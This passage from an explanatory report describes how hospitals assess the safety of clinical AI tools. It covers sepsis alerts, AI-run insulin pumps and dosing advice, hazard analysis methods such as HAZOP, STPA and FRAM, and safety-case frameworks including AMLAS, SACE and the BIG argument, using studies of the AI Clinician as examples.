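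The pathway would expose the problem with ward B's update, which a hospital tracking accuracy alone would record as an improvement. The hospital might first run the new version silently, scoring patients without showing staff the results. This check of the AI's behaviour would show that sensitivity had risen and specificity had fallen, and a committee keen to catch more sepsis might accept the trade-off. Once the alert went live, the person responsible for the workflow would see unanswered alerts pile up and the response rate drop below its limit. The hospital could then raise the threshold, bring in more staff or go back to the old version.

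At the last control point, Sebin and Karaman Sebin want each incident report to include the software version, the output, what the user did and what happened next. Where possible, it should also include how many times staff used the AI, because five near misses in 100 uses would be alarming, but five in 100,000 might not be.

The stages are a tool for analysis, and real events can skip stages, loop back or stop before anyone comes to harm. The same stages can also lead to benefits, so the authors want hospitals to record good effects as well as bad ones.

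Most stages of the scheme have two or three responsible parties, which makes it easy for each to leave a problem to the others. A hospital would do better to name one person for each stage. The authors selected their evidence without a systematic search, and they give no numerical limits. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the scheme in a prospective study. It is a sensible checklist, but its effect on patients is not yet known.

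### Does this replace model-level checks?

The argument shows that model-level checks are not enough on their own. They are still needed, because a good ward cannot make a bad model safe.

Most advocates accept this and include the model's tests in the larger argument. Sebin and Karaman Sebin call the standard accuracy measures necessary and give them their own control point. Leveson describes systems theory as an addition to the study of separate components. York's two methods also complement each other, with AMLAS covering the machine-learning component and SACE covering the wider system and its environment. Preston and colleagues explain that SACE was a companion to AMLAS from the start. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* likewise treats assurance of the AI function as useful but incomplete, because it does not fully address how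 clinicians and AI interact.

A diagram in *Designing AI tools to advance health equity*, adapted from work by Coiera from 2015, places the algorithm inside a computer program, the program inside the interaction between person and computer, and that interaction inside the socio-technical system. A fault in the algorithm can spread outwards, so someone still has to test the algorithm itself. Most advocates of system-level assurance would keep model-level checks.

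Nesting the checks changes how a hospital uses them. Dobbe wants safety requirements to begin with the system and work down to the model. Suppose ward B's nurses can handle about 120 alerts per 1,000 patients before they fall behind. If 20 of those patients have sepsis, the alert needs a specificity of about 90%, so the updated version fails regardless of its sensitivity. The hospital still needs the maker's figures, but it sets the pass mark according to the ward's capacity.

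Most of the case for product checks still holds, but the hospital cannot treat the maker's result as proof that its own care is safe.

### Does "emergent" predict anything?

A sceptic can object that people can always find an interaction to blame after an accident, but calling accidents "emergent" doesn't help them predict which interaction will fail next. Macrae's framework is open to this objection. It lists 25 patterns of risk, from "failure cascades" to "concern quashing", and it is hard to imagine an accident that would fit none of them. Macrae does not rank the patterns by frequency or severity, and presents the framework as something to develop further. Leveson similarly concedes that people have misused the term "systems approach" so widely that it has become "somewhat meaningless".

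*Beyond Normal Accidents*, an engineering paper, accepts that analysts usually cannot predict every accident in a complex system but argues that they can still prevent whole classes of accidents. Leveson gives the example of hospital tubes for oxygen, drugs and feeding. If their connectors do not fit one another, nobody can join the wrong pair, so the hospital can prevent the error without predicting which tired nurse would make it.

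That works where a physical design can remove the hazard. It is less help with a sepsis alert, because no connector can stop a nurse from ignoring the 200th message. A better reply in this case is to give each stage an indicator and an owner, which Sebin and Karaman Sebin's scheme makes possible. The claim is then specific enough to be proved wrong. Before the update, ward B's team could write down that the response rate will fall below 44% if alerts pass 200 per 1,000 patients, and name someone to check after a month. If the rate held at 50%, the team's prediction would have been wrong, and nine patients would benefit instead of eight.

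## How hazards are found in a care pathway

Ward B's team could predict that extra alerts would slow its nurses only because someone had already thought of that hazard. Analysts carry out a hazard analysis, a structured search for ways in which care could go wrong, before anyone writes a safety argument. An NHS hazard workshop is a simple version, but its results depend on who attends and what they think of, and few staff have yet seen a new AI product fail.

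Four methods make the search for hazards more systematic. In HAZOP, a team applies a list of prompts to each step of a process. In STPA, analysts examine who controls what, and with what information. Analysts use FRAM to study how everyday work varies, and SEIPS to describe the people, tasks, tools, environment and organisation around the AI.

### An insulin pump at three levels of automation

An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. In 2018 and 2019, researchers and clinicians on a project funded through a University of York programme studied what might happen if AI ran these pumps in an English intensive care unit. Their main example was a 68-year-old patient with type 2 diabetes and sepsis who needed insulin.

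Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2020), in *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, adapted the six-level scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. Level 0 is a pump with no automation. The smart pumps of the time were at level 2, because they could check the drug and the patient's identity. A level 5 pump would learn how each patient responds to a drug and adjust the dose. For interviews about the project, Sujan, White and colleagues (2022), in *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, reduced the scale to three versions of the job:

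| | Manual | Automated | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before the start | Nurse checks about 70 pieces of information | Pump checks by barcode | Pump checks by barcode |
| Setting up | Nurse enters the programme and limits | Pump programmes itself, with no final human confirmation | Pump also chooses the treatment protocol from the patient's record |
| Changing the dose | Nurse reviews blood sugar results and adjusts the rate | Pump follows a set protocol and calls the nurse if, for example, steroids may make it ineffective | Pump measures blood sugar continuously and changes the rate within set limits |

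The autonomous pump existed only as a scenario, so the hazards that the project found for it are predictions.

### HAZOP and human reliability analysis

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry. It requires a step-by-step description of the process and a team of people who know it well. The team states what should happen at each step, then uses guide words such as "no", "more" and "too late" to imagine how the step could go wrong. For each plausible deviation, the team records the causes, the consequences, any existing safeguards and any further action needed. The result is a table that the team can enter directly into a hazard log.

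Here is how a team might treat one step of the insulin example, in which the autonomous pump reads the patient's blood sugar and sets the rate:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No reading reaches the pump | Blocked sampling line | Pump keeps the old rate while blood sugar falls |
| Too late | The reading is half an hour old | Slow network | Pump corrects a problem that has passed |
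| More | Pump gives more insulin than the patient needs | A nurse stopped the patient's feed, and the pump has no record of it | Blood sugar drops faster than the pump can correct it |
| Other than | The reading belongs to another patient | Someone connected the wrong sensor | Wrong dose |

A manufacturer could find the blocked line on a test bench. The stopped feed is harder to find that way, because the tester would have to know that nurses stop feeds when patients vomit.

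The infusion project used SHERPA, a method similar to HAZOP. SHERPA is a form of human reliability analysis from the 1980s nuclear industry. The analyst breaks a job into small tasks and checks each against a list of typical errors, such as "check omitted" or "action mistimed". The analyst then considers the consequences of each error and what makes it more likely, such as a heavy workload. For the level 5 pump, the clinical team consisted of an anaesthetist, an intensive care nurse and a pharmacist, and the researchers interviewed ten more clinicians.

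One hazard was the handover from pump to nurse. If the patient's blood sugar stays high despite the insulin, the pump has to detect that it can't correct the problem, and its designers have to decide when it should alert staff, whom it should alert and what information it should give them. A staff member in the interviews asked at what point the pump would detect that "there's something really not happening right here". If the alert comes only after the pump has clearly failed, the nurse has little time to respond, but early and frequent alerts add to the alarms on a unit where one member of staff may be exposed to more than 1,000 in a shift, according to research cited in the interview study.

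Another hazard was automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. The pump might manage several septic patients well, then fail to detect that a later one needs tighter blood sugar control. By then the nurse may have stopped questioning the pump.

The third concerned supervision. Suppose the pump assigns a 70% probability to the patient needing a different insulin scale and 30% to the current scale being right. It switches scales and shows an uncertainty marker. The nurse can only supervise this decision if someone has taught her what the marker means and how the pump tends to fail.

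A good device test could expose part of the second hazard if it included enough septic patients, but it would not show whether the nurse noticed the mistake.

### STPA and the control loop

STPA, or system-theoretic process analysis, builds on Leveson's view that accidents can happen when every component works as designed. Its input is a description of the system and of the losses that the analysts want to prevent. The work has four steps:

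1. The analysts list the losses, such as harm to the patient, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives instructions and what feedback comes back.
3. They take each instruction, or control action, and ask when it would be unsafe. It could be missing, wrong for the situation, mistimed, or too short or too long.
4. They work out loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe control action might happen.

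The output is a list of unsafe control actions, each with its causes and a constraint that would prevent it. Suppose a nurse pauses the insulin while the patient has a CT scan and restarts it two hours late. The late restart is the unsafe control action. A loss scenario describes how it came about, which might be that the paused pump made no sound, so nobody noticed it was still paused.

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, July 2026) applies STPA to doctors using AI to help diagnose from medical images. The analysis found 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios. The unsafe actions include the software giving a misleading diagnosis or an incomplete explanation, and the doctor accepting the output without checking it or ignoring the AI altogether. In one loss scenario, the AI's explanation is technically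 correct but does not match how the doctor thinks about the case.

From these results, the authors derived six design guidelines and built a prototype screen to show them in use:

- Explanations should be clear and clinically relevant.
- The screen should show whether the system is still working and how confident it is.
- Doctors should be able to ask for more explanation.
- The design should encourage doctors to think before they accept or reject the advice, for example with a reminder to verify it.
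- Different explanations of the same diagnosis should be consistent, and the screen should point out any conflict.
- The layout should keep mental effort low.

The prototype also includes a summary written by a language model. The authors admit that doctors might rely on the summary and skip the explanations beneath it, so this safety feature could cause automation bias.

The validation covered only a small part of this. Hagiwara and colleagues ran an image classifier on 40 pictures of moles and melanomas, and no clinicians took part. They tested whether different techniques for explaining the classifier's output agreed, on the theory that disagreement should warn the doctor to look again. For two techniques that highlight regions of the image, they divided the area that both highlighted by the area that either highlighted. The average was 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two techniques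 that rank medical concepts agreed more, with an average similarity of 0.70.

This is weak support for the warning. The study counts agreement of 0.4 or less as low, and with an average of 0.13 and a variance of 0.01, the great majority of images must fall below that line, so the warning gives the doctor very little information. In the study's worked example, the software confidently labels an unusual mole a melanoma, and the agreement score of 0.363 is supposed to make the doctor suspicious, but that score is far above the average. The study also gives no figures on whether the classifier was wrong more often when its explanations disagreed. The hazards themselves are plausible, and a planned user study could test whether the screen reduces them.

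### FRAM and work as people actually do it

The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) is based on the idea that people constantly adjust their work to cope with shortages, interruptions and conflicting rules. These adjustments usually help but sometimes cause harm. Analysts use people's accounts of how they do the job, which can differ from the written procedure.

The analyst first identifies the activities that make up the work, called functions. Each function has an input and an output, and may also have a time limit, a control (such as a protocol), a precondition and a resource. The analyst then describes how each function varies, traces how its output affects other functions, and considers how to manage the variation. The result is a map of the work and an account of how small variations could combine into a large effect. For example, a doctor might order a drug aloud on a night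 when the second nurse cannot leave her own patient to check it. The patient then receives the drug without a written order or a second check, although staff can usually manage when only one of these is missing.

For *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (2020), Furniss, Nelson and colleagues mapped 38 functions on the intensive care unit. They held meetings and workshops about once a month between September 2018 and May 2019, and walked through the process twice. Doctors wrote prescriptions on paper, and nurses entered the rate, time and dose into smart pumps.

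The team found that nurses sometimes gave a drug before the doctor had prescribed it. In an emergency, the doctor gave the order aloud and wrote it up later. At other times, when an infusion was about to run out and no doctor was free, the nurse continued it, expecting a new order.

Double checks varied just as much. Two nurses were supposed to check each infusion before it started, but unit policy also required nurses to stay with their own patients. A trainee giving a high-risk drug got a thorough check, but an experienced nurse giving a low-risk one might get a quick confirmation, sometimes after the infusion had begun. Nurses also ran some drugs faster than normal to make room for others, since a patient could be on 10 to 20 infusions. They occasionally used a vein with early signs of infection because delaying an urgent drug seemed worse.

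These findings matter for the design of an automated pump. A maker might program the pump to refuse any drug without a written prescription, and the refusal would pass a device test because it follows the official procedure. But on this unit, according to Furniss and colleagues, such a design "could be disastrous in urgent cases". The paper on the level 5 pump therefore suggests a manual override, with reminders to the doctor to complete the order.

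The evidence comes from one unit, and the clinicians who described the work also co-wrote the study. They were well placed to know about the workarounds, but the study does not show how often staff used them or how often this led to harm.

### SEIPS and the nurse at the bedside

SEIPS, the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety, is a framework for describing a healthcare work system. Analysts watch and interview staff and patients, then describe the people, tasks, tools, environment and organisation, how these combine to produce care, and how this affects patients and staff. The resulting description of the whole system shows what else might change when a hospital changes one part.

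The 2022 interview study recommends frameworks such as SEIPS but did not organise its results by it. Its findings fit the headings well, though, and show what an analyst would get from using them:

| Part of the work system | Concern about an AI-based pump |
|---|---|
| People | Nurses who no longer adjust insulin may lose the skill and be unable to take over |
| Tasks | Nurses become supervisors, which one developer compared to working in a nuclear control room |
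| Tools | The pump may not know about the patient's food or other drugs |
| Environment | More alerts add to the noise and to alarm fatigue |
| Organisation | The hospital may hold nurses responsible for what the pump did |

Sujan and colleagues interviewed 26 people between May and November 2019: 13 hospital staff, five technology developers, four regulators and four former intensive care patients. Participants were generally positive about AI. Many expected fewer errors, and several expected nurses to have more time.

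An intensive care nurse disputed the point about time, explaining that nurses check the pumps while they assess the patient, so a pump that adjusted itself "would probably only free up seconds". During these checks the nurse also looks at the patient, who may visibly worsen before the numbers change, and relatives see that someone is providing care. All four patients valued the company of nurses. One expected the machines to do a good job but would have felt "lost a bit" without human contact.

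Testing the pump would not reveal the loss of this informal check. If the unit gives the nurse work elsewhere, that loss could delay the discovery of an unrelated problem. A hospital could guard against this by scheduling bedside checks of the patient that do not depend on the pump. Nurses on the unit in the FRAM study already reported checking hourly.

Staff also worried about accountability. A nurse imagined a patient dying because a pump had stopped giving a drug that maintains blood pressure, and doubted that a coroner would accept "the pump didn't tell me". Developers and regulators were more relaxed about the rules and considered existing safety standards a good starting point. One participant guessed that about 80% of current practice for medical devices would carry over to AI.

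The interviews are useful for finding hazards, since a single nurse can identify one that everybody else missed. They are weak evidence of how common each view is. Everyone interviewed was from the UK and discussed the same insulin scenario, and the hospital's clinical lead for the study recruited the patients and staff. The interviews also took place before the pandemic and before hospitals had language models.

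### Which method finds more?

*Safety design guidelines* compares several methods by how explicitly they represent the interaction between people and AI. It rates STPA highest and HAZOP in the middle. But the paper makes this comparison to explain its own choice of STPA, and it does not count the hazards each method finds.

In *What kinds of insights do Safety-I and Safety-II approaches provide?*, Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues (2024) compared SHERPA and FRAM by applying both to the same pathway, the care of patients who deteriorate after surgery on a 54-bed emergency unit in England.

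With SHERPA, they found a credible failure at every step. For example, a junior doctor might miss internal bleeding in a young patient who looks healthy. The suggested improvements were mostly familiar, such as adequate staffing, training and less reliance on agency nurses. With FRAM, they learned why staff departed from the protocol. Nurses sometimes delayed a set of observations to let a patient sleep, and worried doctors asked for more frequent observations and to be called at a lower threshold. The suggestions included shared workspaces and care plans that start anticipating complications at admission.

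The methods do not fully explain the difference. The SHERPA analysis drew on four clinicians, while the FRAM analysis drew on 31 interviews and 14 workshops, so a richer picture was to be expected from FRAM. The same researcher also applied both methods. Sujan and colleagues say that this was not an independent evaluation and cannot show which method is better. They cite other work that compares FRAM with other methods, including the accident model behind STPA, across several industries.

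Still, the comparison shows what each approach tends to miss. In SHERPA, a step either succeeds or fails, so it is hard to record that a nurse was late for a good reason. HAZOP has a similar limit when a team examines one step at a time without asking how several small deviations could combine. FRAM can miss simple slips. The infusion study left out errors such as doing the right thing to the wrong object, to concentrate on conflicts in the work, so it would not have picked up a nurse loading the wrong syringe. FRAM's recommendations can also be too broad for a project team to carry out.

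The hazards analysts find with STPA depend on where they draw the system boundary. Hagiwara and colleagues excluded poor data, algorithm faults and imaging equipment problems, all of which can harm patients. SEIPS gives analysts a wide view but no list of specific failures to check for, so a team could fill in every heading and still overlook a late blood sugar reading.

All four methods rely on the analyst's judgement. According to Sujan and colleagues, an experienced analyst can use SHERPA's questions about workload and procedures to investigate the wider organisation, while another can use FRAM narrowly to find and suppress variation. Earlier studies found that SHERPA had good reliability and validity despite its simplicity. A fair test of yield would have separate teams analyse the same pathway in the same amount of time, then compare their hazard lists with the incidents that occurred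 after the AI went live.

Until someone runs such a test, it makes sense to combine a detailed method with a broad one. According to the University of York, the infusion project did this with FRAM, SHERPA and SMART, an NHS hazard analysis tool. Few hospitals could hold 14 workshops for every product they buy. A team with one afternoon would probably do best to apply guide words to the steps that the AI changes, with a ward nurse there to explain how staff really do them.

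## How the safety argument is put together

A hazard workshop produces a list of things that could go wrong. The team must then show, in a safety case, that it has controlled each hazard well enough. The full report may be long, but its core is an argument that a reader can check step by step.

### Where safety cases came from

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) trace the safety case to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail accident of 1988. The most recent addition is high-rise housing, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

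These industries were moving from prescriptive rules to goals. Under a prescriptive rule, an inspector checks that the operator has fitted the required type of valve. Such rules fall behind when technology changes quickly, and the people who run a plant usually know best how to make it safe. A goal-setting regulator therefore states the result it wants and lets the operator choose the means. The inspector then has no checklist, so the operator has to explain in the safety case why the chosen means achieve the goal.

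No regulator could sensibly set one minimum specificity for every AI sepsis alert, because the number of false alarms a ward can cope with depends on its staff and patients. Habli and colleagues concede, though, that industries adopted safety cases because the idea seemed sound, without conclusive evidence that they work.

### How to read one

Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has a different shape for each kind of statement. A goal (a rectangle) is a claim that is either true or false. A strategy (a parallelogram) explains how the author splits a goal into smaller ones. Context (a rounded box) describes the setting or defines a term. An assumption (an oval marked "A") is something the author takes to be true without showing it. Evidence, which GSN calls a solution, goes in a circle at the bottom.

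Here is a small argument, in words, for an imaginary tool that recommends drug doses for sepsis:

- **Goal 1:** Using the tool is acceptably safe for adults with sepsis in this intensive care unit.
  - **Context:** The tool recommends doses of fluid and vasopressors. A doctor decides what to give.
  - **Context:** "Acceptably safe" means that dangerous doses are no more common than before the unit had the tool.
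  - **Strategy:** Deal with each hazard in the unit's hazard log in turn.
    - **Assumption:** The log contains every serious hazard.
    - **Goal 2:** The tool rarely recommends withholding treatment from a patient with dangerously low blood pressure.
      - **Evidence:** Tests on patient records that the developers did not use in training.
    - **Goal 3:** When it does make that recommendation, the doctor notices and treats the patient.
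      - **Assumption:** A junior doctor can reach a senior one at night.
      - **Evidence:** A simulation with the unit's own doctors.
    - **Goal 4:** If the tool stops working, doctors go back to their usual practice without delay.
      - **Evidence:** An unannounced drill.

Reading down the argument, a reader should ask how the author knows that each claim is true. Reading up, they should ask whether the lower statements would be enough to prove the higher one. For example, a register showing that every doctor had attended a training course would not be enough to prove Goal 3, because a doctor can attend the course and still miss an unsafe dose.

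The assumption about the hazard log matters most here. If the log misses a serious hazard, Goal 1 could be false even if all the evidence is sound. Habli and colleagues mark links like this with a black square, which leads to a separate argument for trusting the link. For the log, that argument would cover who drew it up, how they searched for hazards and who reviewed the result.

Many safety arguments have the same outline, so researchers at York publish patterns, which are templates with blanks for the system, its setting and its evidence. AMLAS and SACE both combine a series of steps with such patterns. As a team completes each step, it fills in the blanks using the documents it has produced.

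### AMLAS and the AI Clinician

AMLAS, the York method for the model's part of the safety case, has six stages, which McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, describe along these lines:

| Stage | What the team must produce |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | A description of the model's job and setting, with the safety requirements that it takes on from the wider system |
| 2. Safety requirements | Requirements for the model's performance and robustness that a tester can check |
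| 3. Data | Training and test data, with reasons to think that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
| 4. Learning | A trained model, with evidence that it meets the requirements |
| 5. Verification | Results on separate data, including realistic but difficult cases |
| 6. Deployment | Evidence that the results still hold on the real equipment, inside the real system |

The AI Clinician, the sepsis prototype from Imperial College London, uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns what to do from a score, called the reward, that depends on the results of its actions. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), the developers trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients from a Boston database covering 2001 to 2012. The software divides a patient's stay into four-hour blocks, assigns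 the patient to one of 750 states in each block, and bases its recommended doses on that state. The reward was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and negative if the patient had died.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to this model in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, an early demonstration on stored records.

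For the scoping stage, the team had to decide which dangers the model could contribute to. Doctors do not agree on the best doses for sepsis, so the clinicians on the team chose four situations in which a dose would probably be far too low or too high:

| Hazard | Patient's readings (mm Hg) | Dose judged unsafe | How often doctors had given it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low blood pressure | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
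| Too much vasopressor | Arterial pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 µg/kg/min | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Untreated lack of fluid | Arterial pressure 55 or less, venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Fluid overload | Arterial pressure 75 or more, venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

Arterial pressure here means the average pressure over a heartbeat. Central venous pressure is a poor guide to how much fluid a patient needs, but Festor and colleagues found no better measure in the records.

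Some of these decisions were probably deliberate, so the doctors' figures may be less alarming than they look. Doctors withheld treatment for low blood pressure more often from less ill patients, and may have judged that those patients could tolerate the low pressure. Some patients at the end of life remained in the data even though the team tried to exclude them. Patients with certain brain haemorrhages may also need unusually high blood pressure.

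In the requirements stage, the team turns each hazard into something it can test. For untreated low blood pressure, the steps would be:

1. The harm is organ failure or death.
2. The hazard is that a patient with very low blood pressure goes untreated.
3. The model could contribute by recommending no vasopressor and almost no fluid.
4. The requirement is that, for records with an arterial pressure below 55, the model makes this recommendation no more often than an agreed limit.

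Festor and colleagues compared the model with the doctors rather than setting a fixed limit. They used a range of blood pressure cut-offs because "low" and "high" have no clear definition. The original model chose the unsafe dose less often than doctors in three of the four situations. For untreated lack of fluid, the difference was not statistically significant.

Outperforming the doctors is a weak standard if deliberate decisions inflate the doctors' figures. A fixed limit is clearer. Habli and colleagues give the example of a satellite wildfire-detection system that must identify 95% of the active fires its instrument picks up and locate each to within 200 metres.

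The 2022 study did not cover the data stage, which Festor and colleagues left to the AI Clinician's original 2018 publication. Anyone using the model now would have to justify the data again, because Boston records that end in 2012 may not represent an English unit in 2026. Balance is also a concern, because only 661 of the 984,269 data points combined low arterial pressure with low venous pressure. The model therefore had few examples of patients who probably needed fluid urgently.

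For the learning stage, the team subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a decision in the records matched one of the four unsafe situations, then retrained the model. They chose 30 by trial and error. Doctors had made unsafe decisions at 21,489 data points (2.2%), compared with 20,079 (2.0%) for the original model and 18,929 (1.9%) for the retrained model, which is 12% fewer than the doctors.

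The improvement is modest because the penalty discourages unsafe doses but doesn't rule them out. Grouping patients into 750 states may also limit the improvement. If one state includes patients with pressures just above and just below 55, the model gives them all the same advice.

Earlier work led by Yan Jia, which Habli and colleagues summarise, addressed sudden changes in vasopressor dose, a hazard missing from that list. A sudden fall can make a patient's blood pressure collapse, and a sudden rise can cause dangerously high pressure or an irregular heartbeat. Jia's team counted changes of more than 0.75 µg/kg/min between consecutive doses in 2,160 cases. A reinforcement-learning model for sepsis recommended such a change in 35% of the cases, whereas doctors had made one in 3%.

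The team replaced one of the model's inputs, the time step, with the relative change in dose. It also added a penalty to the loss function, which is the measure of error that training reduces:

*penalty* = λ × max(|*V*| − 0.75, 0)

Here *V* is the recommended dose minus the previous one, and λ is the weight of the penalty. A rise from 0.2 to 0.7 is a change of 0.5, which is within the limit, so it adds nothing to the error. A rise from 0.2 to 1.2 exceeds the limit by 0.25, so it adds 0.25λ. After retraining, the model recommended abrupt changes in 8% of the same cases.

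That is a much larger improvement than the AI Clinician's, although 8% is still more than twice the doctors' rate. The two studies show why a team needs a good list of hazards. None of the four situations in the 2022 study involves a change between doses, so a model could do well on all four and still swing a patient's dose up and down.

The AI Clinician's counts do not amount to verification because they come from the training records. Festor and colleagues also estimated the reward points each way of dosing would earn: 99.5 for the original model, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. They expected the retrained model to score lower than the original because its reward included the new penalties. The scores are not survival rates, and the study did not assess what happened to patients after safe or unsafe decisions.

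### From stored records towards the bedside

The deployment stage had not begun in 2022 and remains incomplete. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to run the software in "shadow mode" in two NHS trusts, comparing its recommendations with the decisions of duty doctors who could not see them. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, the investigators carried out the shadow-mode testing and then planned to run the software live at the bedside in four intensive care units. The bedside study was due to finish in June 2023, but its registry entry has not changed since February 2023, and AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the registry data, lists its status as unknown. Neither study appears to have any published results.

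The best evidence on how doctors might handle such advice comes from a simulated ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* by Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), 38 intensive care doctors each assessed six patients with sepsis, using a mannequin, a working monitor and a paper chart, with a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, the doctor chose doses, saw a recommendation, and then said whether they would stop it if a machine were about to carry it out. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, making four of each doctor's six safe and the other two dangerously high or low.

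The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They either stopped or asked for a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe ones. They looked at the AI's screen more when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't look at its explanations more, which casts doubt on explanations as a safeguard. In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse then argued for the AI's dose. Two junior doctors gave in and accepted a dose they had first stopped.

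This is good evidence that doctors can catch extreme dosing errors when they have time to think. But the doctors in the study were under no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the tool on patients as they arrived. Festor and colleagues add that their cautious definition of "unsafe" may have made the doctors look more vigilant. The study doesn't show how often the real AI Clinician gives dangerous advice.

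Doctors can sometimes improve on poor advice as well as reject it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients. The system's recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall, but significantly worse in complex cases than in others. The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex decisions. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had followed every recommendation. Those who received less prescriptive advice chose it 42.9% of the time. A safety case that predicted patients' treatment from the model's output alone would therefore have been too pessimistic here.

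None of this amounts to a trial with patients. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* calls the lack of prospective randomised trials a major barrier to using "AI clinicians".

### What SACE adds around the model

McDermid and colleagues divide SACE, the York method for the wider system, into eight phases, which a team can repeat as the design changes. For a sepsis dosing tool, the team might ask:

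| Phase | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Which patients, staff and equipment will the tool work with? |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | What if the patient is away for a scan when a new dose is due? |
| 3. Safe operating concept | How do doctor, nurse and software keep dosing safe, on a normal day and in an emergency? |
| 4. Safety requirements | What must the system do to achieve this, and how quickly? |
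| 5. Design | Which requirements fall to the model, and which to people or other equipment? |
| 6. Hazardous failures | What happens if a sensor fails or the model misjudges the patient? |
| 7. Operation outside the context | What does the tool do with a patient it was not designed for? |
| 8. Verification | Do tests and simulations show that the whole arrangement works? |

The hospital could address a problem that retraining left unsolved in the design phase, by adding a simple rule, outside the model, that blocks the maximum vasopressor dose when arterial pressure is above 95. The rule would work whatever the model had learned. But a patient with a brain haemorrhage may need high pressure, so doctors would have to be able to override the rule. The safety case would then need evidence about how they use the override.

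McDermid and colleagues also separate mistakes in how software interprets a situation from mistakes in what it decides. A dosing tool might recommend too much vasopressor because a faulty sensor shows low blood pressure. It might also make the same recommendation from an accurate reading because it has learned a bad rule. A backup sensor would help with the faulty reading but not with the bad rule.

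York developed SACE for autonomous systems such as driverless vehicles, so a hospital has to adapt it to software that only advises. By 2024, engineers had used it less than AMLAS. McDermid and colleagues admit that their approach does not specify precisely how much evidence a safety case needs. Two competent teams could follow every step and still disagree about whether 50 simulated patients are enough.

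### What the NHS asks of people who use AMLAS

AMLAS is not specific to healthcare, so NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023, adds advice for clinical products. It is mainly for manufacturers, but parts of it also concern the hospital.

Before starting AMLAS, the manufacturer should analyse the hazards of the whole care pathway, since every later stage depends on the result. NHS Digital warns that engineers and safety staff are unlikely to identify these hazards correctly on their own. It recommends involving clinicians in this analysis and also when the team describes the pathway, sets requirements, checks the data and tests the installed product.

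The manufacturer should also justify each performance measure it uses. A model can be very accurate on average and still fail on rare forms of a disease, especially if the data contain few examples of them. NHS Digital adds that even a hospital's own historical records can be biased. They reflect years of changing equipment, staff and procedures.

Some requirements are hard to express as numbers. NHS Digital calls properties such as trust "soft constraints" and asks engineers, clinicians and safety staff to agree early on how to judge them. For example, "the output is explainable" is too vague to test. For a dosing tool, the team could define "explainable" to mean that a doctor can say within a minute why the software recommends a dose, and then test this with doctors.

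The manufacturer and the hospital should agree who will install the model, monitor it and manage changes to it. NHS Digital also wants a requirement on drift from the start, which the team must then meet at deployment. If a manufacturer claims it can install and monitor the product safely without the hospital's help, someone should ask for clear evidence.

### How the BIG argument connects the parts

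A hospital could complete AMLAS and SACE without considering whether some patients bear most of the risk while others get most of the benefit. The BIG argument, which stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, adds this question and links four arguments into one safety case:

- The **ethics argument** is at the top. It makes the case that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected.
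- The **system argument** supports it by showing that the whole system is safe in its setting. It builds on SACE.
- The **purpose-specific model argument** covers a model trained for one task, such as recommending sepsis treatment. It builds on AMLAS.
- The **general-purpose model argument** covers a model that its maker did not design for any particular system, such as a large language model.

An ethics argument can rest on several system arguments, each of which rests on one or more general-purpose or purpose-specific model arguments. If a company adapts a general-purpose model to a clinical task, the purpose-specific argument can draw on the general-purpose one.

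Suppose a sepsis tool gives poor fluid advice for patients on dialysis, whose bodies cannot easily get rid of extra fluid. The ethics argument must then cover a group that bears risk and gets little benefit. The hospital might exclude these patients, which changes the operating context in the system argument, or it might require the maker to prove that the tool works for them, which adds a requirement to the model argument. If a nurse later reports that a dialysis patient received too much fluid, investigators can follow the links between the arguments to find which claims no longer hold.

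This traceability is the main attraction of the BIG argument, but the lack of a complete example is a major weakness, and the most important one. Habli and colleagues illustrate the ethics argument with a robot that helps people dress, the system argument with examples including hospital infusions and a satellite, and the model argument with Jia's sepsis work. They do not take any single product through all the parts, and they call for case studies. The plan is credible, but a hospital cannot yet tell from it how much work a full safety case would take.

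### When the maker had no clinical use in mind

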